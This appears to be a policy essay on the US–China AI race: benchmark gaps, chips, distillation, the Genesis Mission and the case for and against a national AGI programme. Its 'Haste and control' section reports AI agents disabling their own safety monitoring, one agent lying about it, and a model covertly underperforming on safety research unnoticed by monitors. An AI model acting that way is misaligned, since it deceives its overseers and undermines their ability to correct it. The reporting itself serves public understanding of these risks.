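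The method of converting points into months can change the estimated lead. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points and four months. At a rate of 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months.

### Why the estimates disagree

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, evaluates AI models for the American government. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. The tests that DeepSeek chose to publish implied a lag of only two months. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Beijing company's model, released in June, was similar overall to an American model from December 2025,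 a lag of six months.

Much of the difference between CAISI's and DeepSeek's assessments comes from their choice of tests. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and kept one of them, PortBench, secret. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent on it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On a well-known public programming test, the gap was much smaller, with DeepSeek scoring 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scoring 81. A company can train a model on problems like those in a public test until its score overstates its general ability. That is the most likely reason the gap was smaller on the public test, though PortBench may also happen to require skills that DeepSeek had neglected.

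CAISI's place in the government could make it too favourable to American companies. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST, the standards institute to which it belongs, quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". But Epoch's independent scores also put DeepSeek V4 just below GPT-5, so CAISI does not seem to have exaggerated that model's lag. Its choice of model affected its estimate of the gap more, because four days before DeepSeek V4 came out, Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, which Epoch scored higher and which was only five or six months behind.

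The commercial tester Artificial Analysis produces the smallest gaps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the company's index. Short programming problems and "agentic" tasks, which a model completes in a series of steps using software tools, make up 58 per cent of the index, so it is a better guide to everyday office work than to general ability. In April 2026 the best open-weight models scored 54, against 60 for GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In August, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 both had 60, against 63 for the leading American model, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) had given Kimi K3 only 57 in July, so scores from different months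 are not strictly comparable.

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. In April 2026, Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg's analysts put it at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

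Such percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are. The gap was 3 per cent on a school mathematics competition, where DeepSeek V4 scored 97 and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but 44 per cent on PortBench. CAISI's overall ratings were 800 for DeepSeek V4 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high. It would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

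The gap also varies widely between subjects, which a single number can't show. In July, Kimi K3 ranked above every American model at building web pages, based on people's preferences. But it solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test written by mathematicians, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

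In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a test by British and American government evaluators, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute still concluded that "China has caught up in frontier AI", the title of a report quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. China had caught up on some commercially important tasks, but not in mathematics or cyberattacks.

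### Copied abilities and unreleased models

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, though analysts told the magazine that this was not the only explanation for China's progress. Chinese companies have also learned to do more with less computing power. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so uneven. American companies restrict what their models will reveal about cyberattacks, so there would be less to copy on that subject. But nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress came from distillation.

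Distillation does not make the test results false, since a customer gets the same abilities wherever the model learned them. It matters more for predicting whether China could take the lead, because a company that depends on copying needs a leader to copy. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate Chinese abilities that come from domestic talent, data and chips from those derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Chinese progress would slow too if most of it were borrowed, but China would catch up if most of it were domestic, and a lag of five months is compatible with either case.

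Laboratories also withhold some models from the public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, and its own staff had been using a version since 24 February. scaling01 estimated that it would score 161 on Epoch's index, above any public model of the time. Counting Mythos does not change the estimate that Kimi K3 was four or five months behind, because Kimi K3 scored lower than American models that were already public. But it makes a large difference to when China will match the best American model. Based on trends in July, scaling01 expected the fastest-improving Chinese companies to reach 161 around the end of December 2026, almost nine months after the announcement. The trend for China as a whole pointed to March 2027, a lag of eleven months.

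People citing the shorter and longer figures may therefore be using the same data. The missile forecasts of the 1950s are a reason to trust the shorter figure, which is an observation, more than the longer one, which is a forecast. Chinese companies also hold models back. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

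### Computing power and chips

The American lead in computing power is larger than the lead in models, but the figures are older and less complete. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. Their list covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Chinese owners had also become more secretive, so China's real share may have been higher.

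Individual companies differ even more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that in one recent year, probably 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Those two are much smaller than Alibaba, so the ratio exaggerates the difference between the countries. Still, a company with more chips can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. If two countries had equally good models, the one that could run ten times as many copies would be stronger.

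American companies design the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using Dutch machines that China cannot buy. Chinese factories have to use older equipment, which makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* judged China "very far behind" in chip production, but noted that it has a long record of catching up in other industries. Chips may be the most durable part of the American lead, though a war over Taiwan would threaten it.

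Chinese companies had partly got round the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The *Business Times* of Singapore, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. A model that starts five months behind is 17 months behind after a year without a replacement, although another Chinese company would probably release a better one in that time.

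Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that China's overall lag could grow to nine months. That would be roughly double the July figure, but about the same as the lag CAISI had estimated for DeepSeek in the spring. The rule's effect will take time to appear, because companies will still be releasing models trained on chips they rented before November. The effect will depend on how strictly officials enforce the rule and how fast Chinese chips improve.

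### Price, adoption and the House report

Chinese companies have gained most clearly on price. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. By May 2026 it had found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but Artificial Analysis found it more expensive than Opus to run on a test of office work, where Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task. This is probably because companies charge by the amount of text a model processes, and Kimi K3 processes more text to reach an answer.

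On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of these models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) said China was trying to get American companies "addicted". The chairmen had spent seven months examining documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and had also received classified briefings.

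The chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The United States had no open-weight model that matched them on both price and performance. The chairmen also concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from American models, whose answers Chinese developers had collected through fraudulent accounts. They described the free distribution of Chinese models as a state strategy to make other countries dependent.

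The House Homeland Security Committee chairman and a fellow chairman wanted the government to support American open-weight models, find out where Chinese ones were running, and punish companies that copied American models. They chose a comparison that supported this policy. Small American telephone companies kept buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE after Congress warned against it in 2012, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

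Documents from three companies can confirm that adoption is real but not how common it is, and the chairmen acknowledged that much of the use was hard to track. The comparison with Huawei is also weaker on dependence than on the difficulty of removal. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if Beijing objects, and can usually switch to a rival more easily than a telephone company can replace its masts. But a developer can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, so a customer may not know it is there. The chairmen also noted that new Chinese licences require some large users to negotiate terms, which could make the next version less of a bargain.

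The chairmen wrote that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, especially cyberattack. Their main example was a September finding by an American AI company that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which five months earlier Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. If the finding is right, Chinese models had improved greatly since Kimi K3's poor results in July, but they were still five months behind. The better argument is that a five-month lag is not very safe, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The lag may therefore do little to protect a hospital's computers, even if it protects an American company's profits.

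Industrial data is the hardest advantage to measure, because no evaluator keeps an index of the factory and robot data that the USCC expects to favour China. According to Caixin Global, Stanford's report found that China led in robots and research papers, while the United States led in private investment and had produced 50 notable models to China's 30. Robots succeeded at only about 12 per cent of the real-world tasks in the report. China may well collect the more useful data, but by April 2026 neither country had used such data to build a generally capable robot.

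### What is China trying to build?

Public evidence suggests that the Chinese government's priority is to spread the use of AI throughout the economy rather than to build AGI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that aimed for AI agents and devices to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The China specialist Kyle Chan gave Congress a consistent account in April 2026. A government project to build AGI would make a lag of five months more alarming, because the state could concentrate chips and researchers that are now divided among several companies.

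The House chairmen's own evidence supports this reading. The State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy had described a strategy of cheap exports that would tie foreign users to Chinese technology. If the Chinese government expected AGI to give its first owner a decisive advantage, it would probably not let its best laboratories publish their models for American rivals to study. Astral Codex Ten describes the Chinese plan as "fast follow", which means catching up in chips, staying close behind in models and winning in applications.

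China's leading laboratories also behave like competing businesses. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot told investors after releasing Kimi K3 that it planned to do the same, as thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3*. If Moonshot depended on renting chips abroad, the state was not giving it all the computing power it wanted.

Some Chinese founders, however, including DeepSeek's, openly want to build AGI, and the House chairmen found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power were helping leading developers survive heavy losses. They also wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If true, this suggests that Chinese leaders had begun to treat those models as strategic assets. Such a restriction would leave foreign evaluators with much less to test.

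Confident denials have a poor record too. The essay *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* quotes one writer's claim that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing to build AGI. The writer was wrong about the resources and about the interest of at least some companies. The essay adds that people who did expect Chinese competition were surprised that it took the form of open models instead of a secret Manhattan Project.

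A secret project could still exist alongside the open models. A large one is unlikely in 2026, because China is short of advanced chips and the project would have to take them from companies that already have too few. A small one would be hard to detect. It is more likely that a private Chinese laboratory would get close to AGI and the government would then take control of it. This could happen even if Beijing had not been racing to build AGI, and its published plans would give little warning.

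## Did Washington start a crash AI programme, and should it?

In 2024 the USCC urged Congress to race to build AGI, but by December 2026 the United States had no public programme to do so. President Donald Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI in scientific research, to the Manhattan Project, but it ran largely on money the government was already spending. Three American companies planned to invest about a hundred times as much in one year as federal agencies had committed to Genesis.

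A shortage of money is therefore a poor reason for a state crash programme. Supporters have better arguments about security and electricity, but the government can help with both without building AGI itself. A declared bid for AGI could also provoke sabotage or war, and rushing makes AI systems harder to control.

### What Congress paid for

The NSCAI's advice had more effect than the USCC's, though much less than its members wanted. They had asked for civilian AI research spending to double every year, which would have brought it to $4 billion in 2023 and $32 billion in 2026. According to Stanford University's AI Index, actual spending in 2023 was about $1.8 billion. In May 2024 four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, again called for $32 billion a year as soon as possible. In 2026 the Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's physics and supercomputing,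 had $8.24 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The National Science Foundation had about $9 billion. Even if both had spent their entire budgets on AI, the total would have been little more than half of $32 billion.

The commission had also wanted $8 billion a year for defence research on AI. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in 2026, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Congress came closest to the commission's advice with an act of August 2022 that provided $52.7 billion for chips, mostly to subsidise factories. The chip shortage during the pandemic probably persuaded more members to vote for it than the commission did.

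Congress had not enacted the USCC's AGI programme by December 2026. In the defence act of December 2025, it told the Pentagon to form a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and what it might mean for the armed forces. The Pentagon had signed contracts that summer with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, but these were for military uses of the companies' models. In November 2026 two House chairmen put American open-weight models first among their recommendations, in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), but these models would not amount to an AGI programme either.

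### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, a year after the USCC's request. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and that the moment required an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

Under the programme, the Department of Energy, whose laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, is to build a platform that gives AI systems access to the government's scientific data. Researchers will use it to train models on that data and to create agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported that the official aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. A model that could only predict how a new alloy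 behaves would help with that, so the work is very different from a race to AGI.

Trump's order provided no money. The table lists later figures from FedScoop, the Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* and MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. The sums overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
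| July 2025 | $265 million | $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency, from a budget law that preceded the order |
| December 2025 | $320 million | Energy Department investments announced under the Genesis name |
| First half of 2026 | $293 million | A competition for research teams |
| April 2026 | $1.2 billion (request) | AI supercomputers under a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum |
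| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 agencies, according to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser |

Much of this was not new. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, found that the December announcement included funding for several projects older than Genesis, such as $79 million for a long-running computing programme and $16 million for a fusion experiment. He concluded that the department was relabelling existing money. The Institute for Progress likewise found that most of the funding came from the department's regular budget.

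Trump's budget request, which the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) dates to 3 April 2026, followed the same pattern on a larger scale. It included $1.2 billion for the new AI office but proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13 per cent, so their combined funding would have risen by only about $100 million. Even if the whole $5 billion were new money and agencies spent it in a single year, that would be about a sixth of the NSCAI's target for 2026.

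### What private spending changes

In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors that they planned to invest a combined $490 billion to $520 billion that year, mostly in data centres and their equipment. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American output in its most expensive year. The same share in 2026 would be about $125 billion, roughly a quarter of what the three companies planned to spend.

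The government paid for the atomic bomb because nobody else would. A private investor could not have sold one, and in 1942 could not have known whether it would work. AI companies already have paying customers, and investors have been willing to cover years of losses in the hope of gaining more customers. Even Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, was to use private money.

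By August 2026 some policymakers were asking how the public might share in the profits from AI. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) examines whether the government should own part of AI companies, mainly as a way to spread the wealth that AI produces. Five years earlier, the NSCAI had described nearly the opposite problem, fearing that too little money was going into research.

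Another $125 billion a year from the government would raise the three companies' spending by about a quarter. The computing power they bought would rise by less than that if builders were waiting for transformers, memory chips or a connection to the grid, because much of the money would go into higher prices. Private funding could shrink. AI shares fell heavily in the autumn of 2026, and if investors withdrew for several years, a government that believed AGI was close would have a much better reason to pay for its development.

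Federal money could still fund useful work that companies neglect, such as research whose results everyone can use, or tests for dangerous abilities. The NSCAI mainly requested funding for that kind of research, and private spending on data centres does not replace it.

### Why some people want a national project

Supporters' first argument for a state programme is that whoever builds AGI will keep the lead. Today people design the next generation of AI models. Once AI systems can do most of that work, each generation could help build a better one faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), by the analysts Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, places this possibility at the centre of Washington's debate on technology controls.

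If automation made research ten times as fast, a country that reached this point four and a half months before its rival would make 45 months of progress at the old pace in that time. A gap that now seems small could then be very large, so estimates that put China only a few months behind do not reassure supporters.

But the rival would reach the same point four and a half months later and speed up too. If progress then levelled off, because chips or ideas ran short, the rival would eventually catch up. To make the lead permanent, the leader would probably have to stop its rival during that interval, by force, threats or sabotage. Supporters rarely spell out this step. Their argument is also about which country comes first, and American companies were already ahead without a state programme.

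The security argument is stronger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading laboratories were far too easy to spy on and that the government would take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028. A spy who copies a model's trained parameters needs only enough chips to run it. In 2024 RAND found that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to protect those parameters from the most capable state hackers. Private companies also have commercial reasons to hire quickly and to let many employees use their best models.

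Secrecy would also make it harder for rivals to distil American models. Yet the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets even under army guard. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. The government could require strict security at private laboratories and help to provide it, as it does for companies that build nuclear submarines. This would bring most of the benefit without merging the laboratories or setting a national deadline.

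Supporters also say that only the state can clear the way for enough power stations and data centres, and the obstacles are real. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency found that delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment were limiting growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceeded what the local grids could support. The federal government can offer land, speed up permits and overrule some local objections.

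Washington was already doing part of this for private companies. In July 2025 Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres, and the Energy Department offered companies sites at its own laboratories. The priority rating that the USCC wanted would change who got transformers first, but it would not increase the number made. To increase production, the government would have to support the factories, which would help everyone who needs electricity.

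A race to AGI might also fail to address much of what China is doing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers competing in other ways, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants them to. In March 2026, USCC staff warned that even successful limits on the computing power China uses for training might not stop it from gaining an advantage in industry. Supporters of a race can answer that a true AGI would run factories better than anything China has, which is reasonable if AGI arrives soon. If it takes twenty years, neglecting factories to pursue it would have been a mistake.

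### Would a rival let it finish?

Eric Schmidt, who chaired the NSCAI, became one of the best-known critics of a Manhattan Project for AI. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every mental task, which the three thought might follow soon after AGI.

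They argue that if the United States built superintelligence and kept control of it, China might be at America's mercy, and if the United States lost control, China might suffer along with everyone else. Either way, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished. They would also be able to find it, because it would need huge data centres with their own power supplies and thousands of staff, some of whom might talk to spies.

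Stopping it would be much easier than building it. A rival could begin by corrupting the training data or the software, so that the model failed for no obvious reason. It could then attack the chips or the power stations, and finally the buildings. The three authors called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with cold-war mutual assured destruction. They thought the great powers were already in this stand-off, and they advised governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which acts would bring which response and by building data centres far from cities.

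This is less of a reversal for Schmidt than it appears. His commission had asked for research money, chips and a better-prepared military. He and his co-authors still wanted the United States to compete in all three areas, but they rejected a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence.

The best reply is that the threat may not be believable. With nuclear weapons, each side knows what an attack looks like and can be nearly certain of retaliation. Nobody has defined how capable an AI project must become before a rival should attack it, and the decisive advance might be a new training method, which would not show up in satellite photographs. A missile fired at a data centre in Texas could start a nuclear war, so a Chinese leader might hesitate until it was too late. Cyberattacks would be safer for the attacker but might delay the project by only a few weeks.

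Another difficulty for the argument is that several American companies have said openly that they want to build superintelligence, yet no public evidence shows that China has tried to destroy their data centres. Perhaps Chinese leaders do not yet believe the companies, or prefer to copy their models. But if the logic of sabotage is right, it applies to private projects as much as to state ones. A state programme would mainly make the threat easier to recognise, because the work would be in fewer places and the president would have announced that the aim was to win.

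### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a broader case in *The Manhattan Trap*, published a few months after the USCC's request. They accepted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. They argued that these beliefs, which could make a race seem necessary, also make one extremely dangerous.

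A government that expects to lose a race for decisive advantage has a reason to attack while it still can. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces might also be able to defeat its makers' attempts to control it, and a race leaves them less time to find out. Even if they kept control, the few officials or executives in charge would hold a power that courts, elections and the army might be unable to check, so the winning country could lose its own democracy.

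Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it can be confident that the other will too. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

An example with invented numbers shows where the disagreement lies. Winning is worth 100 to the United States, coming second −300, and a catastrophe, such as war or loss of control, −900. If neither country races, the result is 0. The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country races and 30 per cent if both do, and two racers are equally likely to win. The expected results for the United States are as follows.

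| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0 | −420 |
| United States races | −100 | −340 |

The United States does better to match China, holding back if China holds back and racing if China races. On these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks China is more than 44 per cent likely to do the same. But if the chance of catastrophe with a single racer were below 10 per cent, the United States would gain by racing even if China held back, so China would have little reason to trust an American promise not to race.

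People who disagree about a race therefore often disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how likely the other side is to show restraint. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can reject the trap argument without making a logical error.

The most serious objection is that a government cannot know whether its rival is holding back unless it can see what the rival is doing. Inspectors might be able to count large data centres and advanced chips, but they would have much more trouble finding a small team with a better method. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on cooperation being achievable as well as desirable, and nobody has yet tested such inspections between the United States and China.

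Their starting point may also be wrong. AI might give a country a large advantage, as better aircraft or a stronger economy would, without letting it disarm a nuclear power. Competition would then make sense and would be much less likely to cause a war. But the case for a crash programme would be weaker, because coming second would not be a disaster.

### Haste and control

People lose control of an AI system when it pursues something they did not intend and they cannot correct or stop it. Hurry makes this more likely because testers have less time to discover how a new model behaves when nothing signals that it is being watched. When testers find a fault, engineers may train away the visible behaviour without finding its cause. A hurried laboratory will also hand more of its research to AI systems, including research on making the next system safe.

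American companies faced these dangers in practice in 2026. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

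A finding the next month was more worrying for anyone who expects AI to do safety research quickly. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks described as AI capabilities research, but only about 10 per cent in matching tasks described as safety research. The model did not tell staff that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. A laboratory working to a national deadline might have accepted the poorer safety work without noticing.

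Time to test models can make a difference. OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned October release because it fell short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is about a third of a lead of four and a half months, so a country with that lead can accept some delay like this and stay in first place.

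All of this happened in commercial laboratories, so it does not show that a government would do worse. Some supporters of a national project think it would do better. Several American companies now race each other, and each can say that another would overtake it if it slowed down. A single project would remove that pressure and could use the national lead to pause when a test went badly. This argument, which is more about control than speed, is probably the best one for a state programme.

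The USCC had not asked for a programme of that kind. When Axios asked the commission's members in February 2025 about losing control of AGI, Michael Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. He granted that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to discuss. His preference is reasonable if somebody can control AGI, but Axios had asked about losing control of it. Governments also set deadlines for their own reasons. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, pressed his staff to test the first bomb in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam.

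### China's response

Chinese leaders have mostly answered American talk of a race by calling for cooperation. In July 2025, three days after the White House published an AI plan subtitled *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The timing made the contrast effective, though his government must have prepared the proposal earlier. Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards in July 2026, and visited Washington that September. According to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and spoke of keeping it under human control.

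A country that is behind gives up little by making these statements, since shared rules might slow the leader more than the countries behind it. China's actions have been more competitive. In November 2026 a bulletin listed in the USCC's *All Announcements* (2026) reported that Beijing had proposed rules to restrict exports of its most advanced AI models. The commission called the rules a new tool in technological competition with the United States. Beijing may have proposed them more because of American chip controls, or fear of what the models can do in a cyberattack, than because of any speech about a race.

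American and Chinese negotiators also discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month the two countries announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

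The American and Chinese governments did not quite agree on what to call the subject. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and the White House said Xi had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's English announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used the name "AI Dialogue". The difference matters because the American name is also the usual word for the machine that *Superintelligence Strategy* warned against racing to build.

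Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the United States and China would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI and create a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both measures would reduce some of the dangers of a race. If the two sides tested models the same way, they might at least agree on how dangerous a model was. A warning could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway software for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

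Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden supported human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Until the two governments publish a common text, Bessent's version is evidence only of what Washington believes it obtained. Neither side has explained how it would check the other's weapons.

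At the same summit Trump opposed global regulation that might stifle AI. Three days earlier his Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent still described an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He insisted that the military agreement was unrelated to that competition. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

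## Where does the comparison between 1957 and AI hold, and where does it fail?

People use the events of 1957 to argue for opposite AI policies. Those who speak of a "Sputnik moment" usually want the country to move faster, while those who speak of a new "missile gap" want it to calm down. The comparison holds best for the people raising the alarm, who in both cases knew little about the rival's intentions and often had something to gain. It holds least well for the technology because, unlike missiles, AI is a product that private companies sell to the public and may lose control of.

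### One phrase, several policies

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China more than 2,500 years ago. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player. That August *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* (2017), an article on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described AlphaGo as a possible second "Sputnik moment", this time a wake-up call for China.

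Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, spread the phrase in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He wrote that more than 280 million Chinese had watched the 2016 match, and that the government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 less than two months after Ke's defeat. Lee's own fund had a stake in the surge of Chinese investment he was explaining. A plan of that size takes more than two months to prepare, so Ke's defeat can hardly have caused it, though the 2016 match may have contributed. According to Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, the Chinese government forbade websites to stream Ke's 2017 match live. Officials seem to have been more worried about embarrassment than eager to rouse the public.

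On 26 January 2025, six days after DeepSeek released R1, the American investor Marc Andreessen posted that the model was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, 2025). Within a week, Rampell, a partner at his firm, published *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025). He admitted that the analogy was imprecise, but used it to criticize President Biden's restrictions on AI and to call for open-source development and light regulation.

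Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech of 27 January, Schumer (2025) said the news showed why he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress. In another speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he asked both parties to pass laws and invest to keep China from reaching AGI first. In 1957, J. Sterling Livingston had similarly used Sputnik as a new reason for reforms he already wanted.

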